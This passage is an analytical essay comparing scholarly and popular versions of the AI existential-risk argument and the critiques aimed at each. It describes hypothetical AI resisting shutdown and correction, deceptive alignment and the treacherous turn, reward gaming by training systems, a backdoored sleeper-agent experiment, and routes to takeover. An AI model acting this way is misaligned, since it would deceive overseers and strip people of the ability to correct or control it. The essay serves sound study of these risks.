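# Which versions of the AI risk argument critics answer

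## The argument, its versions and what counts as answering it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction, or some other loss from which humanity never recovers. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the worry from the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote about machines dominating humanity in 1863, through Alan Turing in 1950 and Norbert Wiener in 1960, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who began to treat it systematically in 2002. The argument now has two main versions. The scholarly version appears in papers, academic books and long technical reports, whose authors state their premises. The popular version appears in trade books, scenarios, open letters, interviews and news. Both have published critics, but it is less clear which version those critics answer, and whether the dispute lasts because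 the two sides are discussing different claims.

In September 2026, for example, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*). The same month, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers not to worry about that scenario. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, sets out an argument with six premises and puts the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, which he later raised to more than 10. If AI has not killed everyone by 2031, Marcus will have been right, but Carlsmith's estimate could stay almost the same. Even Coxon's sentence would not strictly be false, since he wrote "could"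 and was describing what other people believe.

### The argument in five steps

Most versions that turn on the aims of AI systems share a skeleton:

1. People will build AI systems that outdo them at tasks which bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion, and that make and carry out plans.
2. Nobody can yet make sure that such systems pursue only the aims their makers intend, so some will pursue other aims.
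3. A system with almost any aim has reason to gather resources, keep running and resist correction.
4. Systems far more capable than people would succeed in this against human opposition.
5. Humanity would then die out, or lose control of its future for good.

The second step concerns misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims that its makers or users did not intend. This is narrower than malfunction. In Carlsmith's example, a system that tries to make money on the stock market but loses it has failed, but it is not misaligned, because it was trying to do its job. A misaligned system competently does something else, like an employee who steals from the firm. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey article for philosophers by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes two ways in which training could produce such a system. In reinforcement learning, developers score a system's attempts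 at a task, and the training procedure adjusts the system to score higher. Sometimes the score misses what the developers want. One system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, steered in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. In other cases the score is fine but the system generalises badly, as when one learned to collect shields against monsters and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. These toy cases establish that training can produce misalignment, but not how often it would get past the testing of a powerful system.

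Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. The thesis is meant to answer the objection that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough not to want to be. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He leaves open whether an agent with that skill and a monstrous goal would be irrational in some richer sense. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not how likely the systems people actually build are to have bad goals, so a critic can fully accept it and still deny the second step of the argument.

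The third step rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources and self-preservation. An agent whose goal lies in the future is more likely to reach it if the agent still exists then and still has the goal. It therefore has a reason to prevent anyone from shutting it down or altering the goal, even if it places no value on survival as such. Bales and colleagues give the example of a theorem-proving system, which could use money to hire assistants or pay for computers. Bostrom limits the claim to "a wide range" of goals and situations, and to "many" agents. The claim can also fail for one item on his list and hold for others. For example, Peter Salib, whom Bales and colleagues cite, doubts that a system would want to improve itself, since it might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor.

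Many writers support the fourth step by appealing to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can. David Chalmers later rebuilt the argument on what he called a proportionality thesis, *C* = *aI*, where *I* is the amount of intelligence available, *C* is the capacity to design intelligent systems and *a* is a positive constant. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence then brings a 10 per cent gain in design capacity, which goes into designing the next system, and so on. If returns diminish instead, each round adds less and the series may level off. Bales and colleagues think that neither the defenders nor the critics have made a fully convincing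 case, and they raise a more basic doubt about whether intelligence is the kind of quantity that can be multiplied by a constant.

The argument does not require an intelligence explosion, however, and Carlsmith puts less weight on it than some earlier writers did. Bales and colleagues mention two other ways AI could gain power. AI systems could become very numerous, because software is easy to copy, or people could hand over power voluntarily, as when an army gives AI control of its drones. A critic who refutes the intelligence explosion removes one support for the fourth step but leaves these two in place.

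The fifth step depends on what counts as existential. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The standard wording, which covers all intelligent life originating on Earth, comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk* (2013). A world in which people survive but can never again overrule the machines that govern them would qualify. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find that both critics and proponents switch between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential", and they propose reserving "existential" for extinction. Although they are not hostile readers, they misreport Carlsmith. They write that he gives no definition and that his scenarios end in extinction, but the first sentence of his introduction defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's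 long-term potential, and his argument ends in permanent disempowerment.

### Where the versions part

Authors who accept all five steps can still disagree about how strong a conclusion follows. Bales and colleagues describe a small, vocal group, including the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who take extinction to be the default outcome of advanced AI. Others think catastrophe is unlikely but still worth a great deal of effort to avoid. One credible account of how things could go well is enough to weaken the claim that catastrophe is near certain. Such an account does little against the claim that the chance is at least one in twenty, because the critic then has to give grounds for a lower number.

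Versions also differ in mechanism. Swoboda and colleagues separate misaligned goals from accidents and misuse, such as a small group using AI to design a pathogen. The misuse version does not include the second and third steps, because the AI does what its user asks. In other versions, people lose control gradually, without any single system seizing it. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites work by Barrett and Baum and by Sotala in its complaint that readers mistake these many routes for one chain.

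That would matter because probabilities combine differently in a chain and in separate routes (the figures here are only illustrative). Every step in a chain must hold, so five steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before, yield 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. A critic who refutes any one of them brings the total to zero. With separate routes, any one is enough, so three independent routes at 4 per cent each yield 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5 per cent. A critic who completely rules out one of them still leaves about 7.8 per cent.

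Kasirzadeh draws the main distinction about speed, between a "decisive" and an "accumulative" hypothesis. The decisive hypothesis is the familiar one, an abrupt event on a vast scale. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions to markets, politics and public trust wear down a society's resilience until a modest shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. The same person can believe in both a fast and a slow route. One contributor to a 2026 study on human resilience expects that humanity could go extinct quickly through a "rogue AI" or more gradually (Imagining the Digital Future, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, 2026). The objection that people would notice the danger and shut the AI down applies differently to the two routes, because on the slow one there may never be a time when shutting it down looks justified.

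The warnings also cover different periods, though the difference is easy to overrate. Coxon's covers about four years and Carlsmith's almost fifty. Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims came true, and he notes that the main arguments do not require any particular period. Evidence of slow progress is therefore a reason to expect the danger later, and a critic who thinks it will never come needs a separate argument.

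Versions of the argument also differ in what policy they propose, if any. Carlsmith sets policy aside. Forlini faults Coxon for proposing no legislation and naming no project that anyone could shut down. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, asked in a 2023 open letter for a six-month pause in AI development. Someone can accept the risk and think a pause unworkable, or want a pause for reasons unrelated to extinction, so an objection to the pause may not answer any of the argument's five steps.

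### Three kinds of reply

A report might argue, from stated premises, that there is a one-in-twenty chance that misaligned systems will take permanent control by 2070. A critic might respond in any of these ways.

- Answer the stated argument: "The third premise fails, because a system would have to hoard resources for months before it became dangerous, and its owners would retrain it in the first week."
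- Answer another version: "The report is wrong, because no robot army is going to wipe us out by 2030."
- Answer a different question: "Ignore the report, because AI companies enjoy the publicity and biased hiring software is hurting people today."

A critic engages with an argument by stating a premise or inference that a named work contains and giving a reason against it. Only the first critic does this. The reason may be a poor one, since a critic can engage with an argument without refuting it.

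The verdict also depends on the target, the version or claim that the critique argues against. *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) argues against *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that gives dates for its events. Kaveh, a physicist, says he always assumed that superintelligence was possible. He disputes the last step, from a misaligned superintelligence to the death of nearly everyone, mostly by arguing that moving material around the world is slow and hard to hide. This engages with *AI 2027*, but it is a weaker objection to Carlsmith, whose argument requires humanity to lose power permanently but not to die.

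Replies of the third kind are sometimes relevant. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, objects that people who work in AI are not gurus, that most of their predictions have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. This is a fair reply to someone who, like Coxon, cites the beliefs of insiders as a reason for alarm, because that argument appeals to their authority. It does not answer an argument set out as a list of premises. Ball's title also makes the charge of distraction, which concerns how talk of extinction affects public attention. That charge could be correct even if the risk is as large as the pessimists think.

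Many critiques do several of these things at once. Marcus rejects the 2030 date and says that a decade of warnings has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. He also challenges the support for one step by asking how motive and superintelligence together would lead to human extinction. Classifying such an essay under one heading would leave out some of its objections, so it makes more sense to classify each objection separately.

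People can also contradict each other without answering each other's arguments. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, and the models classed 7,526 of 9,182 pairs, or 82 per cent, as incompatible. For conclusions about jobs, the share was 37 per cent. This suggests that the dispute over existential risk is more than a confusion over words, at least among podcast guests. But the pairs include people who never argued with each other. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy reach conflicting conclusions. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to filter out AI-driven persuasion much as spam filters stop junk mail, while Yampolskiy argues that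 guaranteed safety would take hugely complex software with no bugs for a century or more. Neither remark gives a reason to reject the other.

Koçak and colleagues can use such pairs to find where the reasoning divides. In this case both men regard extinction as unacceptable, so they disagree over forecasts and causes. A question they disagree on is a crux for anyone whose view of the risk would change with the answer. Other researchers have looked for cruxes through adversarial collaborations, which are studies that people who disagree design or carry out together to find what divides them.

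### Answering the popular version

Critics have good reason to address the popular version. By Forlini's count, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, and voters and ministers are far more likely to have seen it than a report with six premises. If a government is about to act on the claim that everyone may be dead by 2030, someone should examine that claim, and refuting Carlsmith's argument would not be a substitute.

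*Don't Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) distinguishes the straw man, where the critic attacks a distorted argument, from the "weak man", where the critic picks the weakest argument that opponents actually make, and the "hollow man", where the critic invents a position and attributes it to unnamed people. Aikin and Casey regard none of these as fallacious in itself. Refuting a weak argument can be useful when many people believe it. These moves become fallacious when the critic uses the easy win to end the discussion early, or to suggest that the other side has no better argument and deserves no hearing. So a columnist can fairly refute the 2030 claim, but is wrong to add that this answers the case for AI risk. The scholarly version has a longer horizon, a weaker conclusion and its own premises, and refuting the 2030 claim gives no reason to reject those premises.

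Defenders can cheat in the opposite direction, with what Aikin and Casey call the "iron man": someone makes a poor claim, a critic refutes it, and an ally substitutes a better claim and accuses the critic of missing the point. An ally would be doing this if they told a critic of the 2030 claim that the real argument was always about a modest chance by 2070. In Coxon's case, that reply would also misdescribe his allies. Marcus reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent.

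The same test applies to those who warn of catastrophe when they answer their critics. Swoboda and colleagues observe that the warnings have a substantial academic literature, while the criticism appears mostly in the press and on social media. They take three arguments common there, write them out as premises and conclusions, and find each inadequate. They say they do not attribute the reconstructions to anyone in particular. They treat some loose newspaper arguments more fairly than others usually do, but they do not address the few scholarly critiques, such as the paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, which they name as an exception.

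## How the argument is made in scholarly and technical work

Scholars make several related arguments for AI risk. In Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a single machine quickly becomes vastly more capable than everyone else. Later authors no longer assumed that this would happen quickly or involve only one machine, and in 2025 a group of researchers also dropped the assumption that the machines have harmful aims. An objection can be serious for one of these arguments and irrelevant to another.

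### A sudden jump and a single machine

Bostrom drew on *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve themselves and gather resources unless their designers took special care. His example was a chess-playing robot that would resist being switched off.

Omohundro's case includes what Bales and colleagues call a coherence argument. If a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, someone could charge it a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle until it had nothing left. According to the argument, a system can be safe from such manipulation only if it acts as if it were maximising expected utility, which means choosing the action whose possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, have the greatest total value. Such a system has goals in the sense the rest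 of the argument needs. Critics reply that the link between avoiding manipulation and maximising expected utility is looser than the argument claims.

Omohundro's paper mainly supplies a premise, because a machine that wants power may still be unable to get it. *Superintelligence* adds the rest:

1. Once AI reaches roughly human level, an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility.
2. The first system to go through one could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take control of the world.
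3. Its final goal could be almost anything (the orthogonality thesis).
4. With almost any final goal, it would have reason to gather resources and remove obstacles (instrumental convergence).
5. Existential catastrophe is therefore a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion.

The cautious wording of the conclusion follows Betz (2017), whose *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* reconstructs the book premise by premise. Other careful readers state the conclusion more strongly. Gallow, in the draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), describes Bostrom as calling catastrophe the "default outcome", and the analyst Tom Adamczewski reports the conclusion as "likely". A critic who relied on one of these summaries could attack a bolder claim than the one Betz found in the book.

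Bostrom's case for a fast jump uses two quantities. Optimisation power, *O*, is the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance, *R*, is how hard the system is to improve. The system's intelligence, *I*, grows at the rate d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, most of the effort comes from AI itself, so *O* is roughly proportional to *I*. Growth is then exponential if *R* stays constant and linear if *R* rises in proportion to *I*. If *R* rises faster than that, growth slows down. As Bales and colleagues explain, Bostrom expects recalcitrance to stay level or fall, partly because developers can add hardware and data even when better algorithms are hard to find.

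The speed of the jump affects how many systems end up dominant. If the jump takes a few days, a rival six months behind has no time to catch up. If it takes decades, several projects will probably make it at about the same time, and none can dictate to the rest. Speed also affects what people can learn from testing. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which a system with bad goals behaves well while people can still switch it off and stops behaving well once they cannot. Such a turn is more plausible if no weaker system has already tried one and visibly failed.

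### What remains without the jump

By 2019 several prominent arguments no longer relied on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Adamczewski (2019) traced this change in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*. He found three claims in *Superintelligence*: misalignment is the source of the danger, AI capabilities jump discontinuously, and existential catastrophe is the likely result. By his account, the book's argument depends on the discontinuity to show that one system could gain a decisive advantage, that people could not solve alignment by trial and error, and that a treacherous turn is likely. Without the discontinuity, the first two steps towards catastrophe are still possible, but most of the support for calling catastrophe likely is gone.

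Some authors stopped relying on a discontinuity in AI progress but still argued that misalignment was a risk. Adamczewski names Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, who argued that misaligned systems spreading through the economy would eventually push human values aside, even if progress were gradual. He thought they were undecided on whether this would be an existential catastrophe. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* later stated the basic case in a similar way, with superhuman AI gradually gaining control of the future by accumulating power and resources.

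Others dropped misalignment as well. They worried that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode human values. These arguments do not depend on a jump either, but Adamczewski judged that the harms were rarely existential. He also noted that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's. In 2019, a critic who wanted a fully worked-out argument to answer therefore had good reason to choose *Superintelligence*, even though many of the people it had persuaded were moving on to other arguments.

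Not everyone accepted that the case had shifted so much. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay replying to such accounts, argues that confidence in a discontinuous take-off fell while the basic assumptions stayed the same. Carlsmith similarly writes in a footnote that, for him and others he knows, the basic worry about powerful agents with bad objectives has been fairly constant and never depended on a sudden take-off. This is compatible with most of what Adamczewski found, because people can keep the same worry and still need a new reason to think that nobody will fix the problem in time.

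### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith tries to supply that reason. His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power over people would do for them. Each of his estimates assumes that the earlier premises are true. By 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems (65 per cent).
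2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them (80 per cent).
3. It will be much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
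6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 per cent. The running product starts at 65 per cent and falls to 52, 20.8, 13.5, 5.4 and then 5.1 per cent.

The two estimates of 40 per cent lower the total the most. The first is no higher because the premise concerns only the circumstances a system would actually meet, which developers can partly control, and because Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems. He still expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any circumstances. For the second, he compares a trillion dollars of damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas. A disaster of that size is still very far from the end of human control, and people would have strong reasons to respond to it.

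Since the result is a product, it changes in proportion to each estimate:

| Change to one estimate | New total |
|---|---|
| Such systems are certain to be possible by 2070 (65 to 100 per cent) | 7.9 per cent |
| Alignment is twice as likely to be much harder (40 to 80 per cent) | 10.3 per cent |
| The damage rarely grows into a total loss of power (40 to 10 per cent) | 1.3 per cent |
| Losing power would certainly be an existential catastrophe (95 to 100 per cent) | 5.4 per cent |

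Even raising one of Carlsmith's 40 per cent estimates to 100 brings the total to only 12.8 per cent. Changing one premise is not enough to make doom nearly certain, so Yudkowsky and others who expect extinction by default must disagree with him about several. When Carlsmith used low and high estimates throughout, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. His own central figure moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

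In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10 per cent. The note gives no new estimates for the separate premises, but small increases would be enough. For example, raising the first five to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent brings the total to 10.4 per cent.

People hesitate to assign any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the final probability. To check for this, Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which also comes to about 5 per cent. He admits this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six. He also treats the product as a lower bound, since AI systems could seize power without all six premises being true, so he would add a percentage point or two. A critic who refutes one premise therefore defeats this argument but still leaves a small risk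 from power-seeking AI.

Carlsmith replaces Bostrom's sudden jump with the claim that people may have time to respond and still fail. He expects "warning shots", in which weaker systems lie, break out of test environments or take resources without permission. He gives three reasons why these might not be enough. People can recognise a problem without solving it. More capable systems will be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would detect, so the warnings may stop while the problem remains. And some developers will press on because they see less danger or want the profits. He compares this to climate change, which has kept getting worse even though a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. But he also mentions human cloning, which people have mostly avoided, and the nuclear accidents that led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors.

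His numbers reflect this uncertainty. A reader who thought correction was impossible could set the estimates for serious damage and for its growth into a total loss of power to 100 per cent, which would raise the total from 5 per cent to about 20 per cent. Much of that difference comes from the chance that people avoid or contain the damage.

Carlsmith also distinguishes five things that writers lump together as "take-off": rapid progress, a break with past trends, one group pulling far ahead, feedback from AI-driven research, and a single system improving itself. He assumes none of these, nor that one system will dominate. He points out that chimpanzees are powerless beside humans even though no single human rules the world. Yet *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, lists his report among accounts in which AI systems "rapidly seize control".

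### Goals that come from training

The orthogonality thesis leaves open which goals real systems will have. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, try to answer that from the way developers train them. They assume that a developer first trains a large neural network to predict data, then rewards it for behaviour that human raters approve of. Their argument goes roughly like this:

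1. Raters reward what looks good to them, so training favours systems that exploit the raters' mistakes.
2. Systems that understand their own situation will exploit those mistakes only where they expect nobody to notice.
3. Systems will learn to plan towards goals that carry over to new and larger situations, and some of these goals will be misaligned.
4. A system with such a goal has reason to behave well during training and seek power afterwards.
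5. Sufficiently capable systems that do this could take control from humans.

The evidence is stronger for the early steps. In one experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. It learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it looked to the raters as if it were holding the ball. To test self-knowledge, Ngo and colleagues asked an early version of GPT-4 questions on topics such as its architecture and training, and it answered 85 per cent correctly.

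As evidence that goals carry over, Ngo and colleagues cite a language model that learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. This is good evidence that learned behaviour can generalise, but such a model is far from a system that plans for years towards an aim of its own. Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how far existing networks plan towards goals, and they base their argument on the expectation that such planning will increase.

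"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" suggests three ways a misaligned goal could take hold. Raters might make the same mistake across many tasks, so that a system learns to be convincing instead of truthful. A system might learn to care about the reward signal itself. Or it might learn to pursue something that is only correlated with reward, such as gathering resources, which helps with many tasks. This account also answers the objection that an intelligent system would know what its makers wanted. The system might know, but it does not choose its own goals, because training selects whichever goals earn reward.

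The fourth step, which the field calls deceptive alignment, is the paper's replacement for Bostrom's treacherous turn. Training changes a system when it earns low reward, so a system whose long-term goal differs from what the raters want can protect that goal by pleasing them for now. Because it earns high reward, training leaves the goal in place, and the developers come to trust the system enough to release it. In a 2024 experiment that Ngo and colleagues cite, Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to behave well in training and badly in deployment, with the date as the cue. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived safety training. This is evidence that such behaviour can persist once it exists, but not that ordinary training would create it.

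The last step of the argument, how AI systems would take over, is the least developed. Ngo and colleagues sketch two routes, one in which AI assistants gradually take over decisions in large organisations and one in which AI systems invent new weapons. Critics who ask exactly how an AI would take over are therefore pointing to a real gap. Ngo and colleagues do not think it has to be filled, because they think releasing power-seeking systems would be an unacceptable risk even if nobody could name a specific route.

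Researchers have also begun to combine these versions. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) rewrites Carlsmith's premises as claims that evidence can support or weaken, and includes the claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. It warns that its claims are similar but not identical to his premises.

### The two arguments philosophers treat as central

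In their survey for philosophers, Bales and colleagues sort this literature into two arguments. The Problem of Power-Seeking covers why AI systems would seek power, why they would get it, why that would be catastrophic, and why anyone would build and release such systems. The Singularity Hypothesis is the claim that an intelligence explosion will follow once AI can contribute to AI research. In Chalmers's version, human-level AI leads to AI that surpasses most people, which leads to AI far beyond anyone, unless something intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

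The Singularity Hypothesis does not by itself imply danger, since a vastly capable system could be benign. Bales and colleagues point out that an intelligence explosion could produce a power-seeking system, or a power-seeking system could set off an explosion by improving itself. Bostrom's argument combines an intelligence explosion with power-seeking, while Carlsmith's needs only power-seeking.

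In their survey, Bales and colleagues leave aside misuse and human error. For lack of space, they concentrate on AI systems that pursue their own goals, though the newest major version of the argument does not require such systems.

### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from a claim about institutions. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well at present. One reason is that people steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems cannot run without human work and thought. The argument continues:

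1. AI will become a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, and competition will push firms and governments to use it.
2. As institutions come to need people less, people will have less influence over them.
3. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
4. Loss of influence in one area will weaken people's position in the others.
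5. In the end, humans will probably be unable to command resources or affect what happens, which would be an existential catastrophe.

Governments that depend on taxes from workers have reason to educate and listen to them. States that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect. Governments also need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, and automated forces would remove that check.

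To the obvious objection that governments could tax the AI companies and share out the money, Kulveit and colleagues answer that people who had lost their economic power would then depend on the state for their income, just when the state had stopped depending on them. This is a good reason to doubt that redistribution would be enough, but not to conclude that it would fail, since voters would begin with the power to set its terms. AI Impacts doubts arguments of this kind more broadly, because people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at particular tasks. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that no earlier software could replace people in nearly every role at once.

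No AI system in this scenario has to be misaligned. Each one may do exactly what its owner asks while people as a whole lose their influence, so Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems would not be enough. The process might also look like success, because in a milder form the economy grows and people become richer while control passes to AI. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, by contrast, weakened societies eventually collapse after a shock. Evidence that societies recover well from shocks would count against that hypothesis but would have little bearing on this scenario.

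A gradual loss of control need not be distant or mild. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put an additional 50 per cent chance on humanity slowly ceding control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. The idea is not entirely new, since Bostrom wrote in 2002 about evolutionary pressures eroding human values. But two of Adamczewski's observations no longer hold, because Kulveit and colleagues have made a detailed argument that relies on neither the jump nor misalignment, and they say plainly that the result would be existential.

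### Which objections reach which version

There are other arguments besides these four. AI Impacts lists ten and, for eight of them, names people who have discussed the argument favourably. Carlsmith and Ngo each appear under three, so refuting one argument may not change its author's mind about the risk. AI Impacts also notes that some of the ten describe the same path to catastrophe in different terms, so adding up their probabilities would count some paths more than once.

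Some familiar objections apply to certain versions of the argument more than others. If AI progress turns out to be steady, Bostrom's argument loses its main premise, while the other three were designed to hold even then. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can and should build advanced AI without goals of its own. If he is right, the arguments of Bostrom, Carlsmith and Ngo and colleagues are all seriously weakened, but the gradual account is not, because firms could still replace their workers with the systems he describes. Better testing likewise addresses those three arguments but not the gradual account, in which the systems could pass every test and still cause harm. *Why do we need social singularity?* faults the gradual accounts for assuming uninterrupted technological progress, an objection that would also apply to forecasts of a sudden takeover by a particular date.

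Another objection is that corporations are also powerful and pursue their own ends, yet have not destroyed humanity. AI Impacts lists this as a challenge to arguments about misaligned agents. Carlsmith answers that human abilities limit corporations and human values guide them. Kulveit and colleagues, however, can use the example to support their argument, because corporations sometimes harm the public even now, when they still need human workers and customers.

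In the table, "yes" means that the argument needs the premise, or would be much weaker without it.

| Premise | Bostrom (2014) | Carlsmith | Ngo and colleagues | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people | Yes, by a vast margin | Yes, at some tasks that bring power | Yes, at many important tasks | Yes, in almost every role |
| Ability jumps suddenly | Yes | No | No | No |
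| One system dominates | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI systems plan towards goals | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Some of those goals are misaligned | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Such goals give a reason to seek power | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Systems hide their misalignment | Yes | No, but it raises the risk | Yes | No |
| People have time to respond but fail | No | Yes | Only on the gradual route | Yes |
| Institutions serve people largely because they need them | No | No | No | Yes |
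| Conclusion | Catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion | About 5 per cent by 2070, later more than 10 | An unacceptable risk, with no figure | A substantial risk, with no figure |

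## How the argument changes in popular books, scenarios and news

Outside academic work, people usually meet the argument as an image, a story or a quotation. Scenarios include dates and weapons, which most of the papers leave out. Headlines rarely have space to explain why a machine would want power. Some of the differences from the papers are mistakes, but others arise because the person addressing the public holds a stronger view than Carlsmith or Ngo and colleagues do.

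### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known image in the debate is a machine that destroys humanity to make paperclips. Bostrom used it to make two points in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He wrote that a superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. This is an early form of the orthogonality thesis. Later he imagined well-meaning programmers who make a serious mistake in designing a system's goals. Their machine turns the Earth, "and then increasing portions of space", into paperclip factories, which illustrates misalignment and the pursuit of resources.

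An older encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where Yudkowsky and others developed much of the argument, adds an intelligence explosion, in which the machine makes itself more intelligent because that will help it make more paperclips. The entry also considers the complaint that this looks more like "super-stupidity" than superintelligence, and answers that filling the world with paperclips would be stupid for a human, who values other things, but not for a system that values only paperclips.

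The Alignment Forum, a related site for AI safety researchers, now calls the paperclip maximizer a "squiggle maximizer", after tiny molecular shapes that nobody would ask for. According to its entry, paperclips were chosen as a deliberately unlikely goal, but many readers thought the example was about an AI that someone had told to make paperclips. Yudkowsky has since said it was meant to describe an AI that people gave some other goal, but whose internal workings settled on one that looks arbitrary to humans. Researchers call the first problem a failure of outer alignment, in which developers specify the wrong goal, and the second a failure of inner alignment, in which training produces a goal that nobody specified.

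A critic might object that nobody would be foolish enough to give a powerful machine such a crude instruction. That objection is reasonable against the outer version of the argument but doesn't apply to the inner one. Yet Yudkowsky's account doesn't fit Bostrom's 2003 paper well, because the programmers in that paper make their mistake when designing the goal. A critic who thinks the example is about a badly chosen goal is therefore reading Bostrom fairly, but hasn't answered the argument that Ngo and colleagues make about training.

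Press versions of the argument mostly still give the AI a badly chosen goal. In an article that the Oxford Martin School reproduces, an AI told to maximise production at a paperclip factory acquires resources to increase its own abilities, which illustrates instrumental convergence well. The article also quotes Bostrom saying that a failure to install the right goals "will lead to catastrophe", a stronger claim than the conclusion Betz found in *Superintelligence*. If the quotation is accurate, Bostrom himself left out the book's caution.

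IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing* (September 2026) used the paperclip example again. Its subtitle says that an AI "doesn't have to be evil" to destroy everyone, which is the point of the orthogonality thesis. But the editors illustrated the article with a robot army, and the phrase "designed to make paperclips" again puts the fault in the instruction.

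The magazine's summary of *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh, 2026), an extract from the computer scientist Toby Walsh's book *God AI*, attributes the danger to a "poorly thought out prompt". King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and got exactly that. This explanation shifts the fault from the designers, whom Bostrom blamed, to whoever typed the request. It also changes the remedy, because a user can word a prompt more carefully, but that would not remove a goal that training had already produced.

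In *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), Erik J. Larson argues that thought experiments like the paperclip maximizer reveal less about AI than about human intuitions and fears. He is right that an imagined machine is not evidence of how real ones will behave. That evidence has to come from other sources, such as the experiments Ngo and colleagues cite.

### A statement without an argument

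In May 2023, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk, a sentence of 22 words. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

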